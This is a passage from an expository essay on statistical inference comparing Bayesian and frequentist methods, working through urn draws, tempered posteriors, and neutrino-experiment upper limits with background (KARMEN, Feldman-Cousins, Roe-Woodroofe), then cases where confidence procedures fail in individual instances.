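If the box really is one of the six, the reserve makes the cautious player slower to become sure of it. With box 1, a player who trusts the list completely is typically 99% sure after about 50 draws, while the cautious player needs about 4,400. The probability the cautious player gives to nearby shares, such as 20.5% or 19.8%, falls only in proportion to 1/√n, because telling them from 20% takes many draws. After 1,000 draws, the cautious player's prediction is typically a few hundredths of a percentage point from 20%, whereas D'Agostini's was off by about 10⁻⁴⁰. The frequency is typically off by more than a percentage point, so the cautious player keeps most of the practical advantage over predicting from the frequency.

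The cost in bets is even smaller. A player with £1 could put 90p on the six-box model's predictions and 10p on the continuous model's, and never move money between them. They would always end up with at least 90% of what they would have had by staking the whole £1 on the six-box model. If the box has ten balls and 300 of the first 1,000 draws are white, they would end up with about 50 million times as much as the six-box model alone would have given them. Splitting the money is a good trade unless the player is extremely sure that the list of boxes is right.

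The cautious player also can't fully accept D'Agostini's complaint about frequencies, because a figure below 20% contradicts the available information only for someone who is certain of the list. After 18 white balls in a hundred draws, this player gives the next ball a 19.9% probability of being white, which is lower than the proportion of white balls in any box still on the list.

### Checking the list against the draws

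Another reply is to use the simple model but check its predictions. The posterior probabilities are only relative to the six boxes, so they can't be used to tell whether all six fit badly. If 300 of 1,000 balls are white, box 2 is far more probable than box 1, but box 2 would produce 300 or fewer white balls in less than one run in ten billion.

Edwin Jaynes describes the same situation in *Multiple hypothesis testing*, where a robot applies Bayes' theorem to a batch of widgets. After fifty bad widgets in a row, the robot is almost certain that it has the worse of the two batches it considers, in which one widget in three is bad. A person who saw fifty bad widgets would not believe this and would suspect that the list of possible batches was incomplete.

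Frequentist intervals include a check of this kind automatically. After 30 white balls in 100 draws, the exact 95% interval runs from 21.2% to just under 40%, so it contains none of the six shares assumed to be possible. A frequentist who reports only the maximum likelihood estimate would miss this sign that the assumption may be wrong.

In 1980 the statistician George Box argued that Bayesians need such checks, and that these must come from outside Bayes' theorem. Lindley disagreed, because calculating how often a model gives results at least as extreme as those observed requires considering results that never occurred and deciding which of them count as more extreme. He also thought that an improbable result is a reason to doubt a model only if there is a reasonable alternative. Suppose a series that is meant to be random has a one in every odd place and a zero in every even place. This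 deserves investigation, because a plausible mechanism could produce the alternation. If the ones instead fall exactly on the prime-numbered places, the series is just as improbable, but Lindley could think of no sensible mechanism and would put it down to chance.

Few people would be as calm as Lindley about the primes, since a prankster is a fairly good alternative explanation. Still, Lindley accepted informal checks as a way to notice trouble, and recommended using a simple model until the data suggest it is false. For the boxes, the two sides would do much the same thing. Box's check shows that the list is wrong, and Lindley's wider model supplies the replacement, which the check can't do. The practical difference is that the check can catch errors nobody thought to include in the prior.

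### Giving the data less weight

A third reply is to learn more slowly from each draw. In this method, which statisticians call tempering, a Bayesian multiplies the prior by the likelihood raised to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 1, this is the ordinary theorem, and with η = 0, the prior never changes. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η from the data by testing how well different values would have predicted the results so far, and this largely fixed the problem with their curves.

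Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, derive a form of tempering from the idea that the observed data are only close to what the model would have produced. They consider a laboratory testing whether a chance is exactly 1/2, where small faults in the experiment shift the results to 51%. With enough trials, the ordinary posterior rejects 1/2. To tolerate errors of about two percentage points, they replace the number of trials n with

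$$\frac{1}{1/n + 1/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.02^2} = 1250$$

Ten trials then count as almost ten, but a million count as only 1,248. In the simulations, the probability assigned to 1/2 stayed high when the observed frequency was 51%, and fell, as it should, when the frequency was 56%.

One can do the same for the boxes. To tolerate an error as large as the gap between 30% and 40%, α should be about 1/0.0216, or 46, so that any number of draws counts for at most 46. As the draws from the ten-ball box go on, the posterior settles at about 58% for box 2 and 42% for box 1, and the prediction settles at 31.5%. This is far better than certainty about either box. But if the balls come from box 1, its probability never exceeds 98.6%, and the prediction settles at 20.3%. Miller and Dunson acknowledge this drawback, which arises when the model is more accurate than expected. The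 good result for the ten-ball box also depended on choosing a tolerance to suit an error that the player wouldn't know about.

Tempering helps most when widening the list of shares would not. In the reading test with five questions on each of 20 passages, the true variance of the frequency was three times what independent questions would give. A Bayesian who allows every success rate but assumes independence gets 95% credible intervals that contain the true rate only about 74% of the time. The textbook confidence interval has the same fault. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026) gives a similar example with measurements instead of counts, in which the model assumes a quarter of the real scatter. With many measurements, its 95% credible interval contains the true centre only about 56% of the time.

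For the reading test, η = 1/3 makes the interval about the right width, because a hundred questions then count as 33. Choosing that value requires knowing, or estimating from the data, how strongly answers about the same passage are correlated. Jewson describes several recent methods for setting η. Some are designed to give credible intervals the right coverage in repeated experiments, which is Neyman's standard.

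## Counting events when the background is known

Physicists often know a lot about a process before they start counting. Suppose a radioactive source emits an average of 100 particles a second, and a detector records each particle with probability 0.1. In one second, the detector records 16. Since it records a tenth of all particles in the long run, the obvious estimate is that the source emitted 16/0.1 = 160, but a source of this strength emits 160 or more particles only about once in fifty million seconds.

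The number of particles emitted follows a Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is m, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−m) mᵏ/k!. With m = 100, this is the prior for N, the number of particles the source emitted in that second. The likelihood is the probability that the detector records c of them. Multiplying the two gives

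$$P(N \mid c) \;\propto\; \frac{100^N}{N!} \cdot \frac{N!}{c!\,(N-c)!}\, 0.1^c\, 0.9^{N-c} \;\propto\; \frac{90^{N-c}}{(N-c)!}$$

The number of missed particles, N − c, therefore has a Poisson distribution with mean 90, whatever c is. After 16 counts, the expected number emitted is 106, with a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5. The recorded and missed particles behave as if they came from two separate sources, one averaging 10 a second and the other 90, so a high recorded count is no evidence about how many particles were missed.

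If the detector records nothing, the frequency-based estimate is 0 and the Bayesian one is 90. The detector records nothing in about one second out of 22,000, and in those seconds the source emits 90 particles on average. A frequentist who knows the strength of the source can get both 90 and 106 by averaging over the seconds with the same count.

The estimate c/0.1 is unbiased for any number of emitted particles, but its typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 30 particles, compared with 9.5 for c + 90. Always answering 100 without looking at the detector gives a typical error of 10. The reading therefore adds very little to what was already known, and relying on it alone gives three times the error of ignoring it.

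All this assumes that the source averages 100. At that strength, a count of 16 or more happens in about 5% of seconds, so it is only weak evidence that the source has changed. If the source had strengthened to 160, the answer of 106 would be too low by about 54.

### The same count with less information

Jaynes's *Probability Theory* gives a version of this problem in which the strength of the source is unknown. The detector again records one particle in ten, and it registers 10 counts in the first second and 16 in the next. Two robots analyse the data. Robot A knows nothing about the source, so as far as it knows, the source may have been swapped between the two seconds. Robot B knows that the source is a single long-lived sample in a fixed position, so its strength is the same in both seconds.

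In *Emitter Detector Redux*, Downey reworked the example by computer and got Jaynes's results. Both robots start by treating all strengths as equally probable. From the 10 counts in the first second, both expect that 109 particles were emitted. Robot A treats the 16 counts in the next second as a fresh problem and expects 169 particles in that second. Robot B combines the two readings, expects 137.5, and revises its estimate for the first second from 109 to 131.5.

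Jaynes uses this last step to distinguish logical from causal dependence. The second count can't affect how many particles the source emitted a second earlier. But it is evidence that the source is stronger than the first count suggested, and a stronger source would have emitted more particles that the detector missed.

Here are the three answers for a second with 16 counts:

| What the observer knows about the source | Expected number of particles |
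|---|---|
| Nothing | 169 |
| It has a constant strength and gave 10 counts in the previous second | 137.5 |
| It averages 100 particles a second | 106 |

A frequentist can use the information in the second row too. With 26 counts in two seconds, the estimated strength is 130 particles a second, of which the detector should miss 117. Adding the 16 recorded particles gives an estimate of 133, which is also the value Robot B finds most probable.

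The answer in the first row depends on the prior. Jaynes also tried a prior proportional to 1/s, where s is the strength of the source, and the expected number after 10 counts dropped from 109 to 100. After 16 counts it would be exactly 160. So the frequency-based estimate is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the source, and the 1/s prior is one way of describing that ignorance.

### Signals below zero

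In many experiments, the physicists know the average number of unwanted events rather than the strength of the source. They are looking for a rare process, the signal, but other processes produce events that look the same. These make up the background. If the signal averages μ events and the background b, the total count n has a Poisson distribution with mean μ + b:

$$P(n \mid \mu) = \frac{(\mu+b)^n}{n!}\, e^{-(\mu+b)}$$

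The natural estimate of μ is n − b, which is unbiased but can be negative. With no signal and b = 2.88, it is negative in 45% of experiments.

The KARMEN 2 experiment ran into this problem while looking for neutrinos that had changed from one type to another, a change that the LSND experiment had reported. Roe and Woodroofe describe KARMEN's results as of summer 1998 in *Improved Probability Method for Estimating Signal in the Presence of Background*. KARMEN expected 2.88 ± 0.13 background events, and 1.0 to 1.5 signal events if LSND was right. It had seen no events, so the estimate n − b was −2.88.

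The simplest upper limit is no better. As in the drug trial with no severe reactions, it comes from asking which values would make an empty record surprising. For a 90% limit on the total mean, solving e^(−m) = 0.1 gives m = 2.30. Subtracting the background leaves

$$2.30 - 2.88 = -0.58$$

as the limit on the signal. No possible value is below this, so the confidence interval is empty. Even with no signal, the probability of seeing nothing was only 5.6%, and a rule that rejects any value giving less than 10% must reject them all.

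The 95% limit is 3.00 − 2.88 = 0.12 events. This is a possible value, but it would make KARMEN seem able to rule out a signal that small, when the limit is low only because fewer background events occurred than expected, by chance.

The same thing happens with continuous measurements. A large enough error can make the measured square of a neutrino's mass negative, though the true value can't be. If the result is 1.8 standard errors below zero, the ordinary 90% upper limit is about half a standard error below zero. Jaynes warned of such results in *Prior Probabilities* (1968), where he imagines a quantity known to be no more than 6. An analysis that leaves out this fact might give a best estimate of 8 and a 90% interval from 7 to 9.

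KARMEN's empty interval is consistent with Neyman's guarantee, because a 90% rule allows some intervals to miss the true value. But the physicists can see that this one has missed it, and they still want to know how large the signal might be.

### Why the background drops out

A Bayesian gives negative signals a prior probability of zero, so they never appear in the answer. Suppose all values of μ from zero upwards are equally probable beforehand. After n = 0, the posterior is proportional to the likelihood:

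$$P(\mu \mid n=0) \;\propto\; e^{-(\mu+b)} = e^{-\mu}\, e^{-b}$$

The factor e^(−b) is the same for every μ, so it cancels when we make the probabilities add up to 1. The posterior is then e^(−μ), and μ is below 2.30 with 90% probability. This limit is the same for a background of 0, 2.88 or 50.

The result makes sense, because a total of zero means that no background events and no signal events occurred. Once the physicists know there were no background events, it doesn't matter how many they had expected. The factor also cancels with any other prior for μ that doesn't depend on b.

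If the LSND signal is real, with 1.0 to 1.5 events expected, observing no events is e^(−1.0) to e^(−1.5) times, or 37% to 22%, as probable as it would be with no signal. A physicist who initially considered no signal and a signal of 1.25 expected events equally probable would lower the probability of the signal from 50% to 22%. This is moderate evidence against LSND, well short of a refutation.

### Ranking the possible counts

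Frequentists can also avoid empty intervals. *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals* (Feldman and Cousins, 1997) starts from the fact that Neyman's method lets the statistician choose a set of counts for each possible signal μ, as long as the set's total probability is at least 90%. The confidence interval then consists of every μ whose set includes the observed count. The interval contains the true signal whenever the count falls in the true signal's set, which happens at least 90% of the time. This holds for any choice of sets that doesn't depend on the data.

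The ordinary upper limit leaves out the lowest counts. With a background of 3, zero is left out for every μ, which is why seeing no events produces an empty interval. Feldman and Cousins fill each set in a different order:

1. For each count n, find the allowed signal that makes n most probable. This is n − b, or zero if n − b is negative.
2. Divide the probability of n under μ by its probability under that best signal.
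3. Add counts to the set in order of this ratio, highest first, until their total probability under μ reaches 90%.

For b = 3 and μ = 0.5, the counts enter the set in this order:

| Count added | Best allowed signal | Probability under best signal | Probability if μ = 0.5 | Ratio | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 19.5% | 18.9% | 0.966 | 18.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 22.4% | 21.6% | 0.963 | 40.5% |
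| 2 | 0 | 22.4% | 18.5% | 0.826 | 59.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 17.5% | 13.2% | 0.753 | 72.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 14.9% | 10.6% | 0.708 | 82.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 0.607 | 85.8% |
| 6 | 3 | 16.1% | 7.7% | 0.480 | 93.5% |

The total passes 90% when the seventh count is added, so the set runs from 0 to 6. Zero is included despite its probability of only 3%, because no allowed signal gives it more than 5%. Repeating this for every μ shows that zero belongs to the sets for signals up to 1.08. If the experiment records no events, the 90% interval is therefore 0 to 1.08. No interval can be empty, because every count has a ratio of 1, the highest possible, under its own best signal.

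The method also corrects the common mistake of choosing the type of interval after seeing the data. Feldman and Cousins describe a physicist who reports an upper limit if the result is less than three standard errors above zero, and an interval with two ends otherwise. Each procedure has 90% coverage when used every time, but choosing between them based on the data lowers the coverage to 85% for a wide range of true values. With the new ranking, the interval changes from one type to the other automatically. For b = 3, five events give an interval from 0 to 6.99, and six give 0.15 to 8.47.

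Feldman and Cousins developed the method for neutrino experiments, which usually have two unknowns: how strongly the types of neutrino mix, and the difference between the squares of their masses. A standard approximation accepts every pair of values that fits the data almost as well as the best pair, with the same cut-off everywhere. In a simulated experiment, its coverage ranged from about 76% to 94%. Feldman and Cousins instead calculate a separate cut-off for each pair by simulating many experiments with those values.

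### Credit for background that never came

For an experiment that sees no events, these are the 90% upper limits that Feldman and Cousins give. The last column shows the average limit for experiments with the same expected background and no signal, which they call the sensitivity:

| Expected background | Limit after zero events | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 3.28 |
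| 3 | 1.08 | 4.42 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 5.18 |

The limits get tighter as the expected background grows. Suppose two teams both observe no events. One team's detector has no background, while the other's was expected to record five background events. The team with the worse detector can report a limit less than half as high.

The ranking causes this. The ratio for zero events is e^(−μ), whatever the background b. But as b grows, the counts that rank above zero hold more of the probability, and their total reaches 90% before zero is added.

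Feldman and Cousins raise this objection themselves and ask why an experiment should "claim credit for expected backgrounds" that did not occur. They answer that the objection treats the limit as a statement about how probable various signals are, given the data. A confidence interval depends on how probable the data are, given each signal, and a count of zero is less probable when the expected background is larger. To help readers draw their own conclusions, they advise experimenters with fewer events than expected to publish the sensitivity next to the limit. KARMEN would then report a limit of 1.08 and a sensitivity of about 4.4, which would show that the low limit was luck.

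This warning is fair, but readers still have to decide how to use the limit and the sensitivity to judge LSND's result. The predicted signal of 1.0 to 1.5 events is mostly above the limit and far below the sensitivity. According to Roe and Woodroofe, the KARMEN team claimed to have almost excluded LSND's result. The likelihoods don't support that strong a conclusion, because an experiment that had no background and saw no events would have provided the same evidence about the signal, yet its limit would have been 2.44, above the predicted signal.

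Seeing less background than expected can also mean that the physicists overestimated it. In *Statistical interpretations of the null result of the KARMEN 2 experiment* (1998), Giunti considers what would follow if the uncertainty in the expected background were 1.3 events instead of 0.13. The probability of seeing no background would roughly double, and the simple 90% interval would no longer be empty. The Bayesian limit would stay at 2.30, because the probability of no background events cancels however it is calculated. Feldman and Cousins also separate the limit from the test of whether the count is too low for any signal. They print a limit in italics if the probability of so few events is below 1% even without a signal. An ordinary empty interval combines the test with the estimate, so the physicist learns that the count is unusually low but gets no limit on the signal.

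### Counting only experiments with little background

Roe and Woodroofe propose a frequentist solution that removes the unearned credit. An experiment that records n events in total can't have had more than n background events, so they calculate probabilities only over experiments with at most n background events.

Suppose the expected background is 3 and one event occurs. A signal of 2 would make the total mean 5, and the probability of at most one event would be

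$$e^{-5}(1+5) = 0.040$$

A 90% upper limit would therefore exclude a signal of 2. But the count is low partly because there was little background, which has nothing to do with the signal. The probability of at most one background event is e^(−3)(1 + 3) = 0.199. If the signal is 2, about 20% (0.040/0.199) of experiments with so little background have at most one event in total, so the low count is no longer surprising.

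Roe and Woodroofe put such conditional probabilities into Feldman and Cousins's method. For KARMEN, this raises the limit from 1.08 to 2.42, and the whole range predicted from LSND remains possible. These are their 90% intervals for b = 3, with Bayesian ones for comparison:

| Events seen | Feldman and Cousins | Roe and Woodroofe | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.08 | 0 to 2.42 | 0 to 2.30 |
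| 1 | 0 to 1.88 | 0 to 2.94 | 0 to 2.84 |
| 3 | 0 to 4.42 | 0 to 4.78 | 0 to 4.36 |
| 6 | 0.15 to 8.47 | 0.42 to 8.40 | 0 to 7.60 |
| 10 | 2.63 to 13.5 | 2.64 to 13.46 | 2.63 to 13.19 |

Giunti had suggested another change, which ranks the counts using a Bayesian estimate instead of the best allowed signal. This gives a limit of 1.86 when no events are observed. Roe and Woodroofe note that their own intervals, which use no prior, are closer to the Bayesian ones than Giunti's are.

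There is a mathematical reason for the resemblance. With a flat prior, the posterior probability that the signal exceeds some value m is

$$P(\mu > m \mid n) = \frac{P(\text{at most } n \text{ events} \mid \text{mean } m+b)}{P(\text{at most } n \text{ events} \mid \text{mean } b)}$$

This is the ratio Roe and Woodroofe calculated for one event, so a Bayesian with a flat prior would assign a 20% probability to a signal above 2. The Bayesian interprets that number as a degree of belief, while Roe and Woodroofe interpret it as a frequency among experiments with little background.

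Their proposal in effect changes the reference class. This choice is hard to dispute when no events occur, because the number of background events is then known to be zero. It is more debatable when n is above zero, because the physicists know only that there were at most n background events. Roe and Woodroofe acknowledge that this goes beyond the established reasons for conditioning. They also accept that their intervals are often longer, but call the extra power of the shorter ones "an illusion" if the model describes the experiment badly.

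### How much the prior matters

A flat prior for the signal is only one choice. In the neutrino problem, the expected signal is proportional to sin²(2θ), where θ is an angle that describes the mixing. Someone who treats all values of sin(2θ) as equally probable is using a prior proportional to 1/√μ. Another choice is to apply the same square-root rule to the total mean, which gives 1/√(μ + b). After zero events with b = 2.88, the 90% limits are:

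| Prior proportional to | Upper limit on the signal |
|---|---|
| 1 (flat) | 2.30 |
| 1/√(μ + b) | 2.08 |
| 1/√μ | 1.35 |
| 1/μ | none |

The last prior fails because it puts infinite weight near zero, and the data can't remove that weight because the background alone could have produced any count. The second prior depends on the background. The limit it gives rises from 1.35 with no background to 2.08 here, so at least the cleaner detector gets the tighter limit. But it is odd for a prior opinion about neutrinos to depend on how well a laboratory has shielded its detector.

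Feldman and Cousins think scientists should use Bayesian reasoning with their own priors when making decisions. They object to priors meant to represent ignorance, because a prior that is flat on one scale is not flat on another, and because they think the strength of Bayesian inference is that it can use real information. The Particle Data Group, which publishes the standard reference work on particle physics, had recommended the equivalent of a flat prior in μ. Feldman and Cousins say that they know of no Bayesian basis for this and that the aim was to get limits with safe coverage.

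With a flat prior, the Bayesian 90% limit has coverage above 90% for every possible signal. Suppose the true signal is μ, and k is the largest count for which the limit is below μ. The limit is then wrong only when the experiment sees k events or fewer. By the formula for P(μ > m | n), the probability of this is at most 10% of the probability that the background alone gives k events or fewer, so it is always below 10%.

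For small signals, the coverage is much higher than it needs to be. A flat-prior limit is never below 2.30, so it is correct in every experiment if the true signal is 1.25 events. With a background of 3 and a true signal of 5, it is correct in about 96% of experiments. Feldman and Cousins regard such excess coverage as a defect, because a method that hardly ever excludes the true value also excludes fewer false ones. With the 1/√μ prior, coverage can also be too low. If there is no background and the true signal is 1.4, the limit is below the true signal whenever no events occur, which is 25% of the time.

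In the detector problem, the known strength of the source determines the answer. Here, knowing that the signal can't be negative rules out the absurd results but leaves limits ranging from 1.35 to 2.30. Physicists have to choose a prior or a reference class to narrow that range.

### Porter and Cousins on negative estimates

Physicists still disagree about whether an estimate of −2.88 events is a mistake. Porter (2025) defends it in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* by distinguishing between describing a measurement and saying what one believes about the quantity measured. If KARMEN saw no events, then n − b = −2.88 accurately describes that result on the scale of the signal, and the fact that a real signal can't be negative is irrelevant to the description. The likelihood formula also works for any μ down to −b, and it reaches its maximum at this estimate.

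Porter recommends taking the exact confidence interval for the total mean and subtracting the background from both ends. For KARMEN, the 90% interval would run from −2.88 to 0.12, and the 68% interval from −2.88 to −1.04. He also accepts the zero-length interval that the rough formula n − b ± √n gives when n = 0, because he thinks it describes the measurement exactly. That interval would be as useless for judging how large the signal might be as the interval from 0 to 0 is for a drug trial with no severe reactions.

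Cousins (2025), in *Comment on Frank Porter, "Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution"*, replies that the likelihood is undefined for a negative signal. The total count has a Poisson distribution because it is the sum of independent Poisson counts for the signal and the background. A Poisson mean cannot be negative, so the model exists only for signals of zero or more. This limit is part of the model, not a Bayesian prior. The maximum likelihood estimate for KARMEN is therefore 0. Cousins accepts physicists publishing n − b, provided they call it the observed value and not an estimate of the signal.

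He also predicts that readers who want an upper limit would ignore the negative part of Porter's intervals, and would have nothing left if the whole interval was negative. He thinks this would essentially bring back the problem of the 1980s, when such empty intervals led physicists to adopt Bayesian methods.

Porter's *Response to Comment from Robert Cousins on Confidence intervals* (2025) argues mainly that replacing negative values with zero loses information. With a background of 2.88 events, counts of 0, 1 and 2 would all give a signal estimate of 0. Porter agrees that the true signal is never negative, and uses negative values only to describe results. He calls his function a likelihood at those values too, but would call it "descriptionhood" there if he were not allowed to use the term.

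Porter's point matters when someone combines experiments. Suppose many teams with a background of 2.88 look for a signal that doesn't exist. The average of n − b approaches zero, as it should. If each team reports zero instead of a negative value, the average approaches 0.67 events, and the combined result looks like a discovery. But Cousins also wants every team to publish n and b, which prevents this. He has the better argument about what to call the estimate, because the best-fitting signal has to be one that the model allows. Likewise, the maximum likelihood estimate in the six-box game is 20% when the observed frequency of white is 18%.

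They also disagree about what frequentist results are for. Porter thinks they only describe measurements, and that any statement about the true signal belongs to Bayesian statistics. If a measurement gives −2 ± 1, he would conclude that the signal is probably not much above zero, but he counts this as a belief based on the description. He thinks that confusing description with belief does damage, and gives the example of a psychology journal whose editors banned p-values as invalid in 2015.

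Cousins objects that statisticians have long used "inference" for frequentist methods too, and cites a standard textbook with "Classical Inference" in its title. He thinks Porter could simply warn readers that a confidence interval gives no probability for the true value. Porter concedes that his position may be more extreme than much of the precedent.

Neyman's own use of intervals doesn't fit Porter's account. Neyman wanted people to act as if the true value was in the interval, and nobody can act as if a signal is between −2.88 and −1.04 events. An interval that only describes the data can be entirely negative, but one meant to guide action has to contain at least one possible value.

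The two physicists would publish much the same thing. Both want to report the count and the expected background, and Cousins encourages authors to add a Bayesian interval as long as it isn't the only interval. If a paper reports n = 0 and b = 2.88, readers can calculate whichever limit they trust, using their own prior if they have one.

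## Methods that are right on average and wrong in the case at hand

Empty intervals like KARMEN's also occur outside Poisson counting. Many methods succeed at their stated rate over a long series of experiments, yet the data from a single experiment can show that the method has failed in that case, or that it has certainly succeeded.

### Fifteen balls out of twenty

Suppose someone draws 15 balls from an urn of 20 without putting any back, and gets 3 white and 12 black. The five balls left could be any mixture, so the urn started with between 3 and 8 white balls, or 15% to 40% of the total.

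The textbook 95% interval is

$$0.2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{15}} = 0.2 \pm 0.202$$

or about 0 to 40%. It includes shares of 5% and 10%, which would mean one or two white balls, although three are already lying on the table. The formula assumes independent draws. Multiplying the standard error by √(5/19), the correction for drawing without replacement, shortens the interval to between 9.6% and 30.4%. This still allows two white balls, and it now leaves out seven and eight, which are possible.

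A Bayesian might begin by treating every number of white balls from 0 to 20 as equally probable. If the urn started with R white balls, the likelihood is

$$P(3 \text{ white in } 15 \mid R) = \binom{R}{3}\binom{20-R}{12} \Big/ \binom{20}{15}$$

where each bracket counts the ways of choosing the lower number of balls from the upper number.

| White balls at the start | White balls left | Likelihood | Posterior |
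|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 39.9% | 30.4% |
| 4 | 1 | 47.0% | 35.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 29.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 | 3 | 11.7% | 8.9% |
| 7 | 4 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The expected number of white balls among the five left is 1.18. Laplace's rule gives the same figure, since it assigns each remaining ball a 4/17 probability of being white.

A frequentist can also use these likelihoods, in Clopper and Pearson's exact method with its cut-off of 2.5%. The probability of drawing three or fewer white balls is 0.4% if the urn holds eight and 3.1% if it holds seven, so the method excludes eight and keeps seven. The exact interval is therefore 3 to 7 white balls, or 15% to 35%, and the method has at least 95% coverage for every possible urn. As with the six boxes, most of the improvement comes from using a known fact, in this case the size of the urn.

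### Two readings

The urn's trouble came from a formula that didn't fit the draws. In an example from Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, the calculation is exact and the trouble remains. An instrument measures an unknown number θ, and its error is always +1 or −1, with equal chances. Someone takes two independent readings. If they differ, one is θ + 1 and the other is θ − 1, so θ is halfway between them. If they agree, θ is either one below the reading or one above it, and the rule is to name the value below. The rule is right with probability

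$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = 75\%$$

whatever θ is. But after readings of 9 and 11, θ is certainly 10. After 11 and 11, it could equally well be 10 or 12. Once the readings are in, Berger and Wolpert find it "rather silly" to report 75%.

They are right, and showing it doesn't require a prior. Whatever θ is, the rule succeeds in all the experiments with different readings and in 50% of those with equal readings. A Bayesian would agree with the 50% figure only if 10 and 12 were equally probable beforehand. If 12 was three times as probable as 10, the Bayesian would name 12 and be 75% sure of it.

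Neyman refused to give any probability between zero and one for a particular interval. Lee (2026) thinks frequentists can do better by treating the coverage as a forecast of whether the interval contains the true value. Lee shows that the coverage is the best *constant* forecast under standard ways of scoring forecasts. In this example, a forecast that varies with the readings does better. If the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss), always forecasting 75% gives an average penalty of 0.1875. Forecasting 100% when the readings differ and 50% when they are equal reduces it to 0.125.

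### Three failure times

Jaynes used a problem from industrial quality control, which the blog post *How long will my machine last?* (2023) quotes. A protective chemical keeps a device running safely for θ hours. The device then fails at random, on average one hour after the chemical runs out. Nobody can observe when the chemical runs out. Three devices fail after 12, 14 and 16 hours, so θ can't be more than 12. *The Promise of Bayesian Inference for Astrophysics* (Loredo, 1992) applies the same mathematics to a burst of neutrinos from a supernova, where θ is the moment the burst began.

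On average a device lasts θ + 1 hours, so the average failure time minus one hour is an unbiased estimate of θ. In this case the estimate is 13 hours, which is an impossible value for θ.

The matching interval is no better, because every value in it is too high. In 90% of experiments, the average of three failure times exceeds θ by between 0.147 and 1.826 hours, and no shorter range has this property. The average here is 14, so the 90% interval for θ runs from 12.17 to 13.85. (Loredo, following Jaynes, gives 12.15 to 13.83, apparently because of a sign error.)

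The rule still has exactly 90% coverage for every θ. It gives an interval entirely above the first failure in about 2.7% of experiments, so more than a quarter of its misses are obvious from the data. Its success rate depends on how far the average failure time is above the earliest one:

| Average minus earliest failure (hours) | Share of intervals that contain θ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 98% |
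| 1.0 | 92% |
| 1.5 | 62% |
| 2.0 | 0% |

The Bayesian calculation is short. The probability density of a failure at time t is e^(θ−t) if t is at least θ, and zero otherwise. Multiplying the three densities gives a likelihood proportional to e^(3θ) for θ up to 12, and zero beyond. With a flat prior, the posterior density is

$$3e^{3(\theta - 12)} \quad \text{for } \theta \le 12$$

The posterior density is highest at 12, so the shortest 90% credible interval ends there. Its lower end L satisfies 1 − e^(3(L−12)) = 0.9, which gives L = 12 − (ln 10)/3 = 11.23. The interval runs from 11.2 to 12.0 and is less than half as long as the other one.

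A frequentist can get the same interval from the earliest failure alone. The probability that a device outlasts θ by more than d hours is e^(−d), so all three do so with probability e^(−3d). This is 10% when d is 0.77. So in 90% of experiments, θ is at most 0.77 hours below the earliest failure. This holds for any value of θ and requires no prior.

The earliest failure is the right summary to use because the likelihood depends on the data only through it. Statisticians call such a summary sufficient. Jaynes acknowledged that the Bayesian and frequentist approaches agree if the frequentist uses the earliest failure, but pointed out that many frequentists didn't think a confidence interval had to be based on a sufficient summary. Loredo adds that a Bayesian never has to look for the right summary, because applying Bayes' theorem uses it automatically. This is a real advantage, but only over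 a frequentist who is careless in choosing a summary.

The engineer should also question the model, which assumes that devices fail an hour after θ on average. The second and third devices failed 2 and 4 hours after the first. Under the model, these two gaps would add up to 6 hours or more in only 1.7% of experiments. If the true average were three hours, the Bayesian interval would run from 9.7 to 12.

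### Estimates with the right average

Insisting on an unbiased estimate can have even stranger results. Suppose calls reach a telephone switchboard independently, at an unknown average rate of m every ten minutes. The operator has counted x calls in the last ten minutes and wants to know the probability of no calls in the next twenty, which is e^(−2m). An unbiased estimate T(x) must satisfy

$$\sum_{x=0}^{\infty} T(x)\,\frac{e^{-m}m^x}{x!} = e^{-2m} \quad \text{for every } m$$

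Multiplying both sides by e^m gives

$$\sum_{x=0}^{\infty} T(x)\,\frac{m^x}{x!} = e^{-m} = \sum_{x=0}^{\infty} (-1)^x\,\frac{m^x}{x!}$$

Two such series can be equal for every m only if their coefficients match, so T(x) must be +1 when x is even and −1 when x is odd. The only unbiased estimate of the probability that the telephone stays silent for twenty minutes is therefore 100% after ten calls and −100% after eleven.

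Frequentists have no reason to use this estimate. Replacing −1 with 0 always brings it closer to the truth, so by the standard that Khan applied to Hammersley's rule, it is inadmissible. The maximum likelihood estimate is e^(−2x), and a Bayesian with a flat prior for m gets (1/3)^(x+1). These are the typical errors, in percentage points:

| True average rate | Unbiased | Maximum likelihood | Bayesian, flat prior |
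|---|---|---|---|
| One call every 10 minutes | 99 | 53 | 13 |
| One call every 100 minutes | 57 | 27 | 51 |

The Bayesian estimate does badly in the second row because the flat prior makes such a quiet switchboard very improbable. After ten minutes without a call, the estimated chance of twenty more silent minutes is only 33%.

A method with low average error can also give badly wrong estimates in a particular case. In 1960 Willard James and Charles Stein found a way to estimate three or more unrelated quantities together. For three readings, each with a standard error of 1, their method multiplies each reading by 1 − 1/S, where S is the sum of the squared readings. The total squared error is smaller on average than with the raw readings, whatever the true values. But if the readings are 0, 0.01 and 0.01, the estimates are 0, −49.99 and −49.99. An improved version prevents this by replacing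 any negative multiplier with zero. Berger and Wolpert warn that such failures may not always be so easy to notice.

### Intervals that are certainly right

In 1979 the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld criticized 95% intervals that are certain to contain the true value. He used von Mises's example of a number x between 0 and θ, but with θ known to be at most 15. The standard 95% interval runs from x to 20x. If x is 10, the interval is 10 to 200, which the limit on θ cuts to 10 to 15. That interval must contain θ, because θ was already known to be at least x and at most 15. The same is true whenever x is 0.75 or more, because 20x is then at least 15.

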